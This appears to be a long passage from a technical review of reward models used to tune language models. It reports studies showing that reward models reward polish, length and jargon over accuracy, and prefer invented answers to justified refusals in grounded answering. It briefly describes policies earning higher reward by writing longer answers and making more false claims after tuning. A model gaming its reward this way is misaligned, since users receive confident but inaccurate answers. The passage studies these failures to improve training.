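Bharadwaj and colleagues traced the preferences to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, they looked at those in which only one answer had a given feature. The answer with a list was preferred in 65.5% of such pairs, and the answer with jargon in 54.4%. They describe these labels as human choices and conclude that reward models can turn a slight leaning in the data into a much stronger preference.

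Their own numbers fit a somewhat different explanation for jargon. The reward models chose jargon in 47.5% of the test pairs, less often than the training labels did, while the human testers chose it in only 20.9%. In ordinary data, an answer with technical terms may well come from a more capable model or contain more information, so labellers choose it despite the jargon. Once rewriting has removed those advantages, people see only the jargon and dislike it. A reward model trained on the ordinary pairs would learn to reward the jargon as well, so amplification isn't needed to explain the result.

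Retraining showed more directly that the data are responsible. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, sometimes adding a few hundred ordinary pairs. Afterwards, the models chose answers with jargon about 26 percentage points less often and longer answers about 15 points less often. Their average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, the general test, barely changed.

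The reward models' disagreement with people rose after they were retrained against features they had not overvalued, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Both increases are within the margin of error, but overcorrection is plausible, because pushing a reward model away from a feature it already values correctly would leave it with the opposite bias.

### What happens when the wrong answer is the polished one

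A test of whether reward models favour polish over accuracy has to set the two against each other. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this with questions on factual chat, maths, code and safety. For each factual chat question, the researchers had GPT-4o write a correct answer and prompted it to write a version with factual errors. They kept the 183 questions for which human checkers confirmed that the first answer was correct and the second was not.

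Each answer comes in three styles. The first is GPT-4o's normal output, which is detailed and has Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o strip the formatting to make a plain version, then summarise that to make a short one. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question.

| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
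|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | Same style | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Same style | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Same style |

In the hard comparisons the wrong answer has the richer style, and in the easy ones the correct answer does. A reward model that gave higher scores only for richer style would get 0% of the hard comparisons right, 50% of those where both answers have the same style, and 100% of the easy ones. A model that scored only content would be equally accurate on all three.

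In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored a longer wrong answer above a correct one. The question was about Schrödinger's cat. The model gave 4.48 to a short answer that correctly named quantum superposition, 4.47 to an answer that differed only in saying "entanglement" instead, and 4.66 to an answer with the same mistake and one extra clause. By the formula for the best policy, with β at 0.1, tuning on these scores would multiply the odds of the correct answer over the short wrong one by only 1.1. It would multiply the odds of the long wrong answer over the correct one by 6.

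Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in October 2024. The model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right across the four areas, 74.7% of the same-style ones and 46.6% of the hard ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. The next table shows results for factual chat alone. Its last four rows are 13-billion-parameter reward models from the Tulu family, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different source.

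| Reward model | Hard | Same style | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 80.0% | 94.7% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 52.1% | 75.4% | 86.2% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 80.3% | 82.7% | 72.9% |
| Tulu, trained on Chatbot Arena | 12.6% | 54.3% | 87.6% |
| Tulu, trained on Nectar | 15.9% | 48.1% | 74.5% |
| Tulu, trained on StackExchange | 20.2% | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| Tulu, trained on HH-RLHF | 52.8% | 59.7% | 61.2% |

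The Skywork model picked the correct answer in 80% of same-style comparisons, but in only a third of the hard ones, where the wrong answer had the richer style. It failed on the hard ones mostly because its scores gave more weight to style than to accuracy, not because it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Tulu model trained on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, did little better than chance even when the styles matched, so its scores come close to measuring style alone.

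The four Tulu models share a design and an amount of data, so comparing them shows how much the source of the preferences matters. The gap between easy and hard comparisons was 75 percentage points for the model trained on Chatbot Arena and only 8 for the one trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. But the HH-RLHF model got just under 60% of the same-style comparisons right, fewer than the StackExchange model, which was far more easily swayed by style. Removing a bias towards polish does not appear to be enough to teach a reward model to recognise errors.

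Not every reward model is biased towards rich style. SOLAR did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, so it leaned towards plain, short answers. A developer who tuned with it might get terse answers, and the same bias would favour those answers even when they are wrong.

The same-style comparisons are not perfectly matched for length. In factual chat, the wrong detailed answers were on average about 16% longer than the correct ones, both with and without formatting, so reward models that score longer answers higher were at a slight disadvantage even in these comparisons.

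Developers sometimes hope to keep style from outweighing accuracy by scoring the two separately. Nemotron, for example, gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity. When Liu and colleagues plotted both scores, the correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers to safety questions, where an answer either refuses a dangerous request or fulfils it. In maths and code, the correctness scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped, and a separate score does not help much if the reward model cannot distinguish the two.

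### Finding errors when nobody controls the style

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models detect factual errors, without controlling for style. This part of the benchmark has 475 previously unreleased questions that people wrote while using chatbots. Each question has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it scores the accurate answer highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

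The answers come from a range of language models, some of which were instructed to make subtle factual errors. Two language models then judged each answer's accuracy independently, and Malik and colleagues kept a label only when both agreed, with spot checks of the results. This is a cheap way to label long answers on many subjects, but it probably makes the test easier, because an answer is dropped if only one judge misses an error and labelled "accurate" if both miss it.

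The Skywork model that scored 33.9% on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons picked the accurate answer 69.9% of the time in RewardBench 2. These results are compatible because the accurate answer is always plainer than its rival in RM-Bench's hard comparisons, while in RewardBench 2 it may be plainer or more polished. A reward model can therefore score fairly well on average over ordinary answers even if it reliably fails whenever accuracy and polish conflict.

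Newer reward models do better on these questions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a successor of the same size, scored 84.6%, with about half the earlier model's error rate. The highest factuality score among the top models that Malik and colleagues list was 87.2%, for LMUnit, a language-model judge with 72 billion parameters. General chatbots used as judges were not clearly better than the small Skywork model. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5%. These 2025 results don't control for style, so they don't show how far the newer models have overcome the bias that RM-Bench measured.

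Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones models make on their own. When a model errs on its own, it writes a statement to which it assigns a high probability, as it does with true statements. A reward model built on a similar language model may rate the false statement as equally plausible. A planted error may stand out because it departs from what the model would otherwise have written.

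RM-Bench allows a rough comparison between planted errors and a model's own mistakes. The wrong answers in its maths and code questions are mistakes GPT-4o made, while those in factual chat contain planted errors. With styles matched, the older Skywork model was right 65.9% of the time in maths and 56.9% in code, against 80.0% in factual chat. This only hints that a model's own mistakes are harder to catch, because the subjects differ too. If they are harder, tests with planted errors overstate how well a reward model will catch the false statements a policy actually produces.

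### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar ones

Most of these tests use everyday chatbot questions, popular maths and coding problems, or requests for advice and summaries. General preference data contain plenty of similar material, so the tests measure how much polish counts on the kinds of tasks a reward model was probably trained on. Polish could count for more or less on tasks missing from the training data.

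How much polish sways a reward model can depend on the subject. The toy model of recipes and tax assumed otherwise when it gave polish a single weight. In the detailed RM-Bench results for factual chat, InternLM2-20B-Reward got 23.7% of the hard comparisons and 92.4% of the easy ones right, so style swayed it heavily. In maths it got 67.4% of the hard ones and 64.9% of the easy ones right, so style hardly mattered. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a preference for polish measured on familiar questions will be the same on new ones.

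When the answers matched in style, the reward model did slightly worse in maths than in chat (68.2% against 73.4%), so it was not simply better at maths. Its training had probably taught it to ignore presentation in maths but not in conversation. If so, we can't predict from its results in either area how strongly it would favour polish on tax questions.

The choice of data also affects which errors a reward model can detect. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public collections of preference data, and found that the Tulu mix was better for factuality while Skywork was better for safety and for keeping to the topic. Combining the two gave a higher average than either alone, whichever language model the training started from. These results are what one would expect if each collection covered things that the other lacked.

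A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. Of the benchmark's six parts, factuality was the most closely correlated with answer quality.

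The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to tune a language model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before tuning. The best results slightly exceeded 60.3, the average of a comparable model trained by direct preference optimisation. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 did about equally well, provided that they suited the model and the prompts used in tuning.

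Results were much worse when the reward model was built on a different language model from the one being tuned, which caused the largest drop. Performance also fell significantly when a reward model had learned only from Skywork data and the tuning used prompts from the Tulu mix. A reward model can thus do well on a broad benchmark and still be a poor guide on prompts unlike those it learned from. However, the results are averages over nine tests, which don't separate factual accuracy from other skills. Both prompt collections are also general, so they differ far less than unrelated subjects such as recipes and income tax.

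## What changes when a task was missing from the reward model's training data?

General preference data tends to leave out some tasks, and a well-studied example is grounded answering, where a model must answer from supplied documents and decline when they don't contain the answer. In the usual arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. When the search misses the relevant passage, the best reply is that the supplied passages don't contain the answer, as with the question about washing the jacket.

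### How the test works

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark for such tasks. It has 2,000 pairs of answers, each with the documents that the answers should rely on. A judge should consider, in this order, whether declining to answer was right, which answer the documents support better, which is more complete, and which is more concise. The benchmark divides the pairs into eight groups of about 250, and each group tests one of these steps on either questions or summaries.

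To check whether people share these priorities, Xu and colleagues examined 411 pairs of summaries that human annotators had already rated. The preferred summary was at least as factual as the other in 94% of pairs and left out less information in 89%. Most of the 94% comes from 301 pairs in which both summaries had the same factuality rating. In the other 110, annotators preferred the less factual summary about 25 times.

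The pairs about declining to answer fall into two groups. In the first, the documents contain the answer, which is paired with a plausible but unjustified refusal written by a language model. In the second, the documents lack the answer, and a language model wrote both a refusal that names the missing information and an answer it invented after being told not to admit ignorance. The refusals and invented answers in the second group have nearly identical average lengths, so a simple preference for longer answers would not decide these pairs.

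A reward model that scores each answer separately would pick the better of two answers 50% of the time by guessing. A generative judge reads both answers together and may favour whichever comes first, so Xu and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order, and counted a success only when the judge picked the better answer both times. Under this rule, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. Percentages for the two kinds of model are therefore not directly comparable.

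### A blanket preference for attempting an answer

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) ran the benchmark on four open reward models trained on general preferences. One was a revised version of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. When the documents contained the answer, this model scored the real answer above the refusal in 92.8% of pairs. When they didn't, it correctly scored the refusal higher in only 8.0% of pairs (20 out of 250). Random scoring would get about half of these right, so the model was consistently scoring the invented answer higher.

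The table restates the results as the share of pairs in which each model preferred the attempted answer to the refusal. The last row shows results for a reward model that Coman and colleagues trained for grounded answering.

| Reward model | Answer in the documents | Answer not in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 92.8% | 92.0% |
| Skywork, 27B | 88.8% | 76.8% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 78.8% | 87.6% |
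| InternLM2, 20B | 84.4% | 68.8% |
| RAGferee, 24B | 92.4% | 18.4% |

Whether the documents contained the answer made almost no difference to the small Skywork model. Its 92.8% score does not show that it can recognise a justified answer, because always preferring the attempt would have scored 100% on those pairs. The two larger general models did respond to the documents, but still preferred the invented answer most of the time.

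The reward models seem to have favoured compliance, as those of Verhoeven and colleagues did, which is not quite the same as favouring polish. Language models wrote both replies in the unanswerable pairs, at equal length, and the refusals were specific and courteous. Unsupported claims did still affect the scores. When both replies attempted an answer to a question, the small Skywork model picked the better-supported one in 72.8% of pairs.

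A preference for length did appear elsewhere in the benchmark. In the pairs that test conciseness in answering questions, the worse answer is on average more than twice as long as the better one, often because a language model padded it with quotations. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model picked the longer answer in 84% of these pairs, and the small Skywork model did so in slightly under half.

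Training language models as judges may make them more likely to reward an attempted answer over a justified refusal. Six of the generative judges that Xu and colleagues tested were built on Llama 3.1 models, which they also tested without any judge training. The untuned 8-billion-parameter model picked the justified refusal in both orders 43.2% of the time, compared with 12.0%, 22.0% and 26.4% for the three judges built on it. The untuned 70-billion-parameter model did so 48.0% of the time, compared with 11.2%, 32.4% and 42.0% for its three judges. However, five of the six judges were better than their untuned models at preferring a real answer where one existed. Xu and colleagues suspect that the poor results on refusals are an unintended effect of judge training.

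All these judges had instructions that a refusal is right when the documents are insufficient, but the instructions did not undo the training. Simplifying the prompt helped somewhat. When Xu and colleagues told the judges to consider only whether declining was valid, results on unanswerable questions improved more than on most other groups.

None of this proves that the missing training pairs caused the failure. Coman and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of examples of declining in the judges' training data, but they did not test this explanation on those judges. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) makes the general point that a benchmark can't isolate the effect of unfamiliar data unless it controls the training data. Adding the missing pairs and seeing what changes gives better evidence.

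### Training on 4,000 pairs about support

Coman and colleagues built such pairs from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries, each with ten short passages labelled by whether they contribute to the answer. They looked for the full web document behind each contributing passage and marked the question as unanswerable if any of these documents was unavailable. Such questions are hard to judge because the remaining documents are often about the right subject and lack only the fact needed to answer the question.

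Coman and colleagues then took 50,000 questions, balanced across subjects and levels of difficulty, and had language models from several developers answer them. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the answers. For an answerable question, the chosen reply had to address the question and be accurate according to the documents, while the rejected reply failed at least one of these tests. For an unanswerable question, the chosen reply declined to answer and the rejected one attempted an answer. Tone, formatting and length were not criteria. They also balanced how often each model's answers were chosen and rejected, so that a reward model could not lower its loss by recognising a model's style.

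This produced 5,000 pairs, of which 4,000 were used for training. A tenth of the 5,000 concerned unanswerable questions, so the training set probably had only about 400 such pairs. The largest reward model trained on this set, with 24 billion parameters, preferred the justified refusal in 81.6% of the benchmark's unanswerable pairs. Its overall accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 59.7% for the larger Skywork model, the best of the four general scoring models. The new reward models beat every earlier model on the benchmark even when trained on only 1,000 pairs.

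Some of the advantage could come from the underlying language models. Coman and colleagues started from Qwen and Mistral models, while the general reward models used Llama, Gemma and InternLM. There is some evidence against this explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored about the same on the benchmark as untuned judges (28.0% and 29.7%). As reward models, the Qwen trained on the new pairs reached 70.0%, and the Llama trained on Skywork data reached 59.4%. But a model's skill as an untuned judge may not predict how well it learns from preference pairs, and nobody in these studies trained the same language model on both datasets.

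In a second experiment, Coman and colleagues kept the same language models but trained them on questions and answers without the documents. The 24-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 56.9%, below the best general reward model, and the other three fell by 16 to 20 percentage points. On 500 held-out pairs from the new collection, the largest model dropped from 81.8% to 51.4%, about what guessing would give. But the researchers also stopped using the factuality labels to choose pairs, so the drop reflects both changes.

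### What the new pairs left out

The next table gives the range of scores across the four general reward models and across the four trained on the new pairs.

| Better answer is the one that... | General | RAGferee |
|---|---|---|
| declines, when the answer is missing | 8–31% | 66–83% |
| answers, when the answer is there | 79–93% | 92–93% |
| the documents support (questions) | 71–77% | 83–87% |
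| the documents support (summaries) | 61–68% | 67–76% |
| is more complete (questions) | 47–64% | 58–66% |
| is more complete (summaries) | 70–73% | 63–67% |
| is more concise (questions) | 16–53% | 71–86% |
| is more concise (summaries) | 38–50% | 52–57% |

The four new models did worse than the four general ones on completeness in summaries. With 251 pairs in that group, a 5-point difference between two models could be chance, but every new model scored below every general one. This is probably because the new collection contains no summaries and Coman and colleagues did not label answers for completeness. Training on a small, specialised collection can thus improve a reward model on one task while making it worse on another that the collection leaves out. The loss is modest compared with the gain on unanswerable questions, but it would matter to a developer who needed summaries.

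The new models also did worse on a second benchmark for grounded answering. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) has 1,485 pairs that test combining several documents, citing sources, declining to answer and handling conflicting documents. The 24-billion-parameter model scored 61.5%, against 74.1% for the larger Skywork model. Coman and colleagues blame the benchmark, because the general models lost only about 3 to 5 points when the documents were removed. Most of the pairs can apparently be ranked without reading the documents.

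That criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain everything. The 24-billion-parameter model improved to 67.9% without the documents, so they were making its answers worse. The documents may often be irrelevant, as Coman and colleagues suggest. Their models may also have learned to use documents in a way that suits short search questions but fails when an answer has to combine several sources. If so, the second benchmark tests another task that the 4,000 pairs didn't cover.

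A single language model produced all the labels in the new collection, and Coman and colleagues did not compare them with human judgements. They also did not use any of these reward models to tune a policy, and they call the models' usefulness for tuning an open question. Their results concern only how reward models rank answers that other models have already written.

### Does learning to decline carry over to a new subject?

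A developer would need far less new data if a reward model could learn when to decline on one subject and apply the rule to others. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested this in law in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that answers it. They either mixed that passage with nine irrelevant ones or replaced it with irrelevant ones, then had four language models answer from these passages. A language model labelled the answers, which produced 1,220 preference pairs.

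Franzone and colleagues mostly tested implicit reward models, which score an answer by the probability that a language model assigns to it. Two such models improved on the legal pairs after direct preference optimisation on pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, which are not specifically about law. Training mainly on Victorian criminal law also raised accuracy on questions about American housing statutes by 16.2 percentage points. Part of what these models learned was therefore not specific to a subject, unlike what Razin and colleagues' reward models learned from maths. The difference may be that answers in both the legal and general pairs are judged by whether the supplied documents support them, whereas maths and chat pairs have little in common.

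Length also mattered here, but before the new training most of the models favoured shorter answers, not longer ones. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its words' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer grows. Differences in length between chosen and rejected replies also affected what the models learned. The best results, up to 25.6 points above the starting model, came from combining length-balanced legal pairs with general pairs.

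### How much accuracy do reward models lose on other unfamiliar data?

Grounded answering might be an unusually bad case, because it reverses a rule that works well in chat. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied a milder change. They trained reward models on one collection of preferences and tested them on others of the same broad kind, either helpfulness or harmlessness. They mainly studied strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, but for comparison they also trained strong models on the original labels. The table gives the comparison models' accuracy on helpfulness, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

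| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

In every column, the model trained on the same collection did best, and the others scored 4 to 12 points lower. The gap averaged 5.2 points across helpfulness and harmlessness and two families of language model. These losses are moderate compared with those of Razin and colleagues' maths-trained models, which fell to chance level on chat and code. The comparison suggests that the loss grows as the new task becomes less like the old one, though the two studies differ in too many ways to estimate how quickly.

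The worst case in the table would be hard to detect with ordinary tests. A developer who trained a model on HelpSteer3 and tested it on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs would see 79.3% accuracy, with no warning that accuracy falls to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues stress that several things change at once between these collections. HelpSteer3 prompts are more than three times as long as Anthropic's, and its preferred answers are about seven times as long. People labelled both collections, while GPT-4 supplied the judgements for UltraFeedback. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore reflect different tastes between two groups of labellers rather than a weaker ability to recognise true statements.

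Le and colleagues also tried to reduce the loss. They suspected that training on a narrow collection overwrites the language model's general features, so they added a penalty for moving its internal representations away from their original values. The clearest result came from a strong model trained on a weaker model's HelpSteer3 labels. The penalty raised its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as the model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels. With a Qwen model, the same transfer remained poor at every penalty strength, so overwritten features can't fully explain the loss.

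Le and colleagues did not tune a policy either, but they used some of their reward models to pick the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The penalty improved the choice by about 2 percentage points on average.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) varied prompts and answers separately, in some tests by changing the language. Accuracy fell in both cases, but it fell more with unfamiliar answers than with unfamiliar prompts. This is awkward for developers, who can choose which prompts to use in tuning but can't fully control how the policy's answers will change.

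Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) may have found a case of this in mathematics. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Across seven language models, these scores helped ordinary instruction-tuned maths models find better solutions. They did not help reasoning models, which are trained to write long working before they answer, and sometimes made their results worse. The reward models' unfamiliarity with this kind of working would explain the difference, but the reasoning models' greater skill would also explain at least part of it, because it leaves less room for a scorer to help.

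### When the reward model is wrong and confident

Since tuning responds to the size of a lead as well as its direction, a reward model's confidence matters too. LeVine and colleagues measured calibration, meaning how closely that confidence matches the model's accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a three-point lead amounts to 95% confidence that the higher-scoring answer is better. If such verdicts turn out right only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident by 35 points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

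error = Σ (share of verdicts in group) · |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|.

Suppose a policy gives an accurate answer 80% of the time on every prompt, and a reward model scores the accurate answer higher on only 60% of prompts. If the gap between the two scores is always 0.4 points, the reward model's confidence is 60%, which is well calibrated. By the formula for the best policy, tuning with β at 0.5 then leaves overall accuracy at about 80%. A reward model that ranks just as many pairs correctly but always has a gap of three points is overconfident. Tuning with it at the same β lowers accuracy to about 60%, because the policy then gives the higher-scored answer on nearly every prompt, even where that answer is inaccurate.

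LeVine and colleagues found that unfamiliar prompts and answers lowered the reward model's accuracy and changed its calibration. A large gap between two answers' scores on a new task is therefore not good evidence that the model has ranked them correctly. The researchers also adapted a method from image and text classifiers to flag unfamiliar inputs, so developers would at least know when to distrust the scores.

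### Are the errors a lean towards polish?

A fall in accuracy doesn't show which kinds of answer the reward model wrongly favours. Random errors would pull accuracy towards 50%, and only a systematic bias towards certain kinds of answer can push it well below that, as happened with unanswerable questions. Most of the other results lie between 50% and 80%, where accuracy alone cannot distinguish random errors from a systematic bias.

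In Le and colleagues' statistics, the preferred answer was the longer one in 56% of HelpSteer3 pairs, 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs and 56% of UltraFeedback pairs. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would therefore do about equally well on all three, so a reliance on length could not by itself explain the drop in accuracy from one dataset to another. A model might still fall back on length when the other things it learned no longer help. The HelpSteer3 model scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, only 2 points better than always choosing the longer answer, but nobody has checked whether it reached that score by favouring length.

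Newer reward models also often misrank answers when the appropriate style depends on the request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles, with a separate prompt to suit each answer. In one set, a terse, formal answer suits a prompt for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a long, chatty one suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly and put the right answer first of four 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, so real requests may be easier or harder. But if a reward model adapts this poorly to explicit requests, it may favour polished answers where they don't suit the request, even when accuracy is not at stake.

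In Le and colleagues' harmlessness datasets, the preferred answer was longer in only 34% to 43% of pairs. A reward model that had learned nothing from chat except to prefer longer answers would score below chance on these pairs, much as the Skywork model did on unanswerable questions. Le and colleagues tested transfer only within helpfulness and within harmlessness, so they did not measure whether this happens.

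## Does tuning on such a reward make a model's answers less accurate?

Tuning a policy on a reward model's scores lowers accuracy only if the answers the reward model favours are wrong more often than the policy's other answers to the same prompts. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to tune a policy and compare its answers before and after. Fewer studies have done this than have tested reward models on fixed pairs of answers, and many of those that did measured skill at maths, programming or following instructions rather than whether individual claims were true.

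### Learning from better-informed texts

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) counted true and false claims. In a pilot experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write short biographies, with 500 people as subjects for training and 183 for testing. An automatic checker split each biography into single claims and judged each one using retrieved text. The score, called factual precision, is the share of claims judged true, averaged over the biographies.

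Lin and colleagues thought the model would need training texts more accurate than its own, so they had it write some with retrieved documents in its prompt. The documents raised its precision from 39.1% to 55.4%, but training on these texts made the model worse. The table gives the average number of claims per biography.

| Version of the model | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
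| Untuned | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untuned, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own texts | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on texts written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference-tuned on its own texts, ranked by the checker | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference-tuned to favour texts written with documents over its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Lin and colleagues used direct preference optimisation for the preference tuning. Accuracy improved when the model itself wrote both biographies in a pair and the checker picked the better one, but it fell sharply when every preferred biography came from the version with documents and every rejected one from the version without.

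The likely reason is that the better texts contained facts the model did not know. Suppose a training biography gives an obscure actor's birthplace, which the model could find only in the documents. Training makes the model more likely to name a birthplace in other biographies, but does not teach it where other obscure actors were born. Without documents, it guesses a plausible town. The claim counts fit this explanation better than a simple preference for saying more. In the test, texts written with documents contained slightly fewer claims than the untuned model's own (34.5 against 36.4), yet the model tuned to favour such texts made 47.6.

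The preferred biographies were more accurate on average, so incorrect preference labels did not cause the damage. A reward model that scored the policy's own answers for accuracy would probably not have caused this damage, because it can only favour answers that the policy already gives. The pilot matters most to developers who add preference pairs to fill a coverage gap and train the policy on them directly, because correct labels are not enough if the preferred answers contain facts the policy has not learned.

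### Rewarding helpful, detailed answers

Lin and colleagues' main experiment is closer to ordinary chatbot training. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers, then had that model grade its own answers to about 20,000 further instructions. It graded how well each answer followed its instruction, and it had no documents to consult, so it could judge facts only from memory. They turned the grades into preference pairs and tuned the model on those pairs. FAVA, in the table, is a mixed set of 141 questions that require knowledge.

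| Test | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7% → 42.3% | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| Factual chat questions | 38.6% → 41.6% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 |
| FAVA | 54.4% → 52.9% | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 |

After preference tuning, a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's new answers to its earlier ones in 72.9% of comparisons. Tuning also made biographies 22% longer and answers to the other questions about two thirds longer. False claims increased in all three tests, but so did true ones, and precision (the share of claims that are true) did not always fall.

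Precision fell on biographies but rose on chat questions because the extra claims were less accurate than the model's earlier claims in biographies and more accurate in chat answers. The tuned model made 11.7 more claims per biography, but only 3.5 more true ones, or 30% of the increase, whereas about 44% of its claims were true before tuning. On the chat questions, true claims made up 53% of the increase, compared with 37% of claims before tuning.

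The FAVA result depends on how precision is calculated. Of the 7.9 extra claims per answer, 6.9 were true, and precision across all claims pooled together rose from 45% to 51%. The reported score fell because it averages the precision of each answer, so an answer with five claims counts as much as one with fifty.

A reward for detail reduces accuracy more on subjects that the model's training data barely covers. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the tuned model wrote a detailed biography of the little-known Marianne McAndrew that was full of errors, while the earlier version kept its answer short. Both versions wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, who likely appears much more often in the training data.

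The reward was also not the main cause of the errors in the finished model. Before any tuning, with five example biographies in its prompt, the model had a precision of 53.1%. Fine-tuning on the human-written answers lowered that to 44.7%, and preference tuning lowered it by another 2.4 points. A developer who compared only the original and finished models would blame the reward for a loss that came mostly from the fine-tuning.

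Lin and colleagues also found that a model can make fewer false claims and be just as helpful. They fine-tuned it on its own answers to factual questions and on human-written answers to everything else, and added preference pairs chosen by a fact checker. Precision reached 47.9% on biographies, 48.7% on the chat questions and 58.9% on FAVA. The GPT-4 judge preferred this version to the one tuned for helpfulness alone in 51.2% of comparisons.

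These results come from one old family of models, and a change of 2.4 points across 183 biographies is small. The scorer was a language-model judge, not a reward model trained on pairs that left out a task, so the experiment shows what can happen when a reward gives accuracy too little weight, whatever the reason.

### What developers report from larger training runs

Recent reports on how developers trained whole models cover unfamiliar prompts in more detail, but factual claims in less. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers used a reward model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 82,000 preference pairs. When they tuned a policy on prompts unlike those in the pairs, training often became unstable or collapsed, which they attribute to misleading rewards. They therefore took all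 the tuning prompts from the reward model's training data.

Wang and colleagues also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, because a program can check those answers more reliably than a reward model can. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the score on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 short problems, by 2%. That is less than one problem, and they do not say how often they repeated the run, so the figure is weak evidence on its own. The collapses are stronger evidence, but Wang and colleagues do not say how many there were.

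The same training run also improved skills that the reward never directly scored. Although the training prompts included no mathematics or programming, tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 71.6% to 75.1% on AIME 2025 and from 56.7% to 67.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the model becoming less wordy and repetitive, which let it do more useful reasoning within a limited length.

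The reward model's low scores for unfinished reasoning contributed to this improvement. The reward model normally scored only the final answer, but if the policy ran out of room before finishing its reasoning, the reward model received the whole unfinished text. Its training data had contained no such text, and it usually gave these responses a low score, which discouraged the policy from rambling. A reward model's scores on unfamiliar text can therefore help the policy by chance.

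But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit, the same model fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. Wang and colleagues note that the tuning prompts resembled those in IFEval, and that the reward model favoured qualities people like even when they conflicted with a strict instruction. The drop therefore seems to have happened because the reward model put too little weight on following instructions exactly, not because the prompts were unfamiliar.

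Reward model size also mattered. Wang and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the policy tended to earn higher rewards by writing longer answers, while with the largest, answer lengths stayed much more stable and the AIME 2025 score was about 3% higher. Programming scores differed by no more than 1%. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter reward models had scored 92.0 and 95.2 on RewardBench, so their scores on a general test were of little use in predicting how differently they would behave. A larger reward model seems to learn more from the same kind of preference data, perhaps because it has more knowledge from earlier training.

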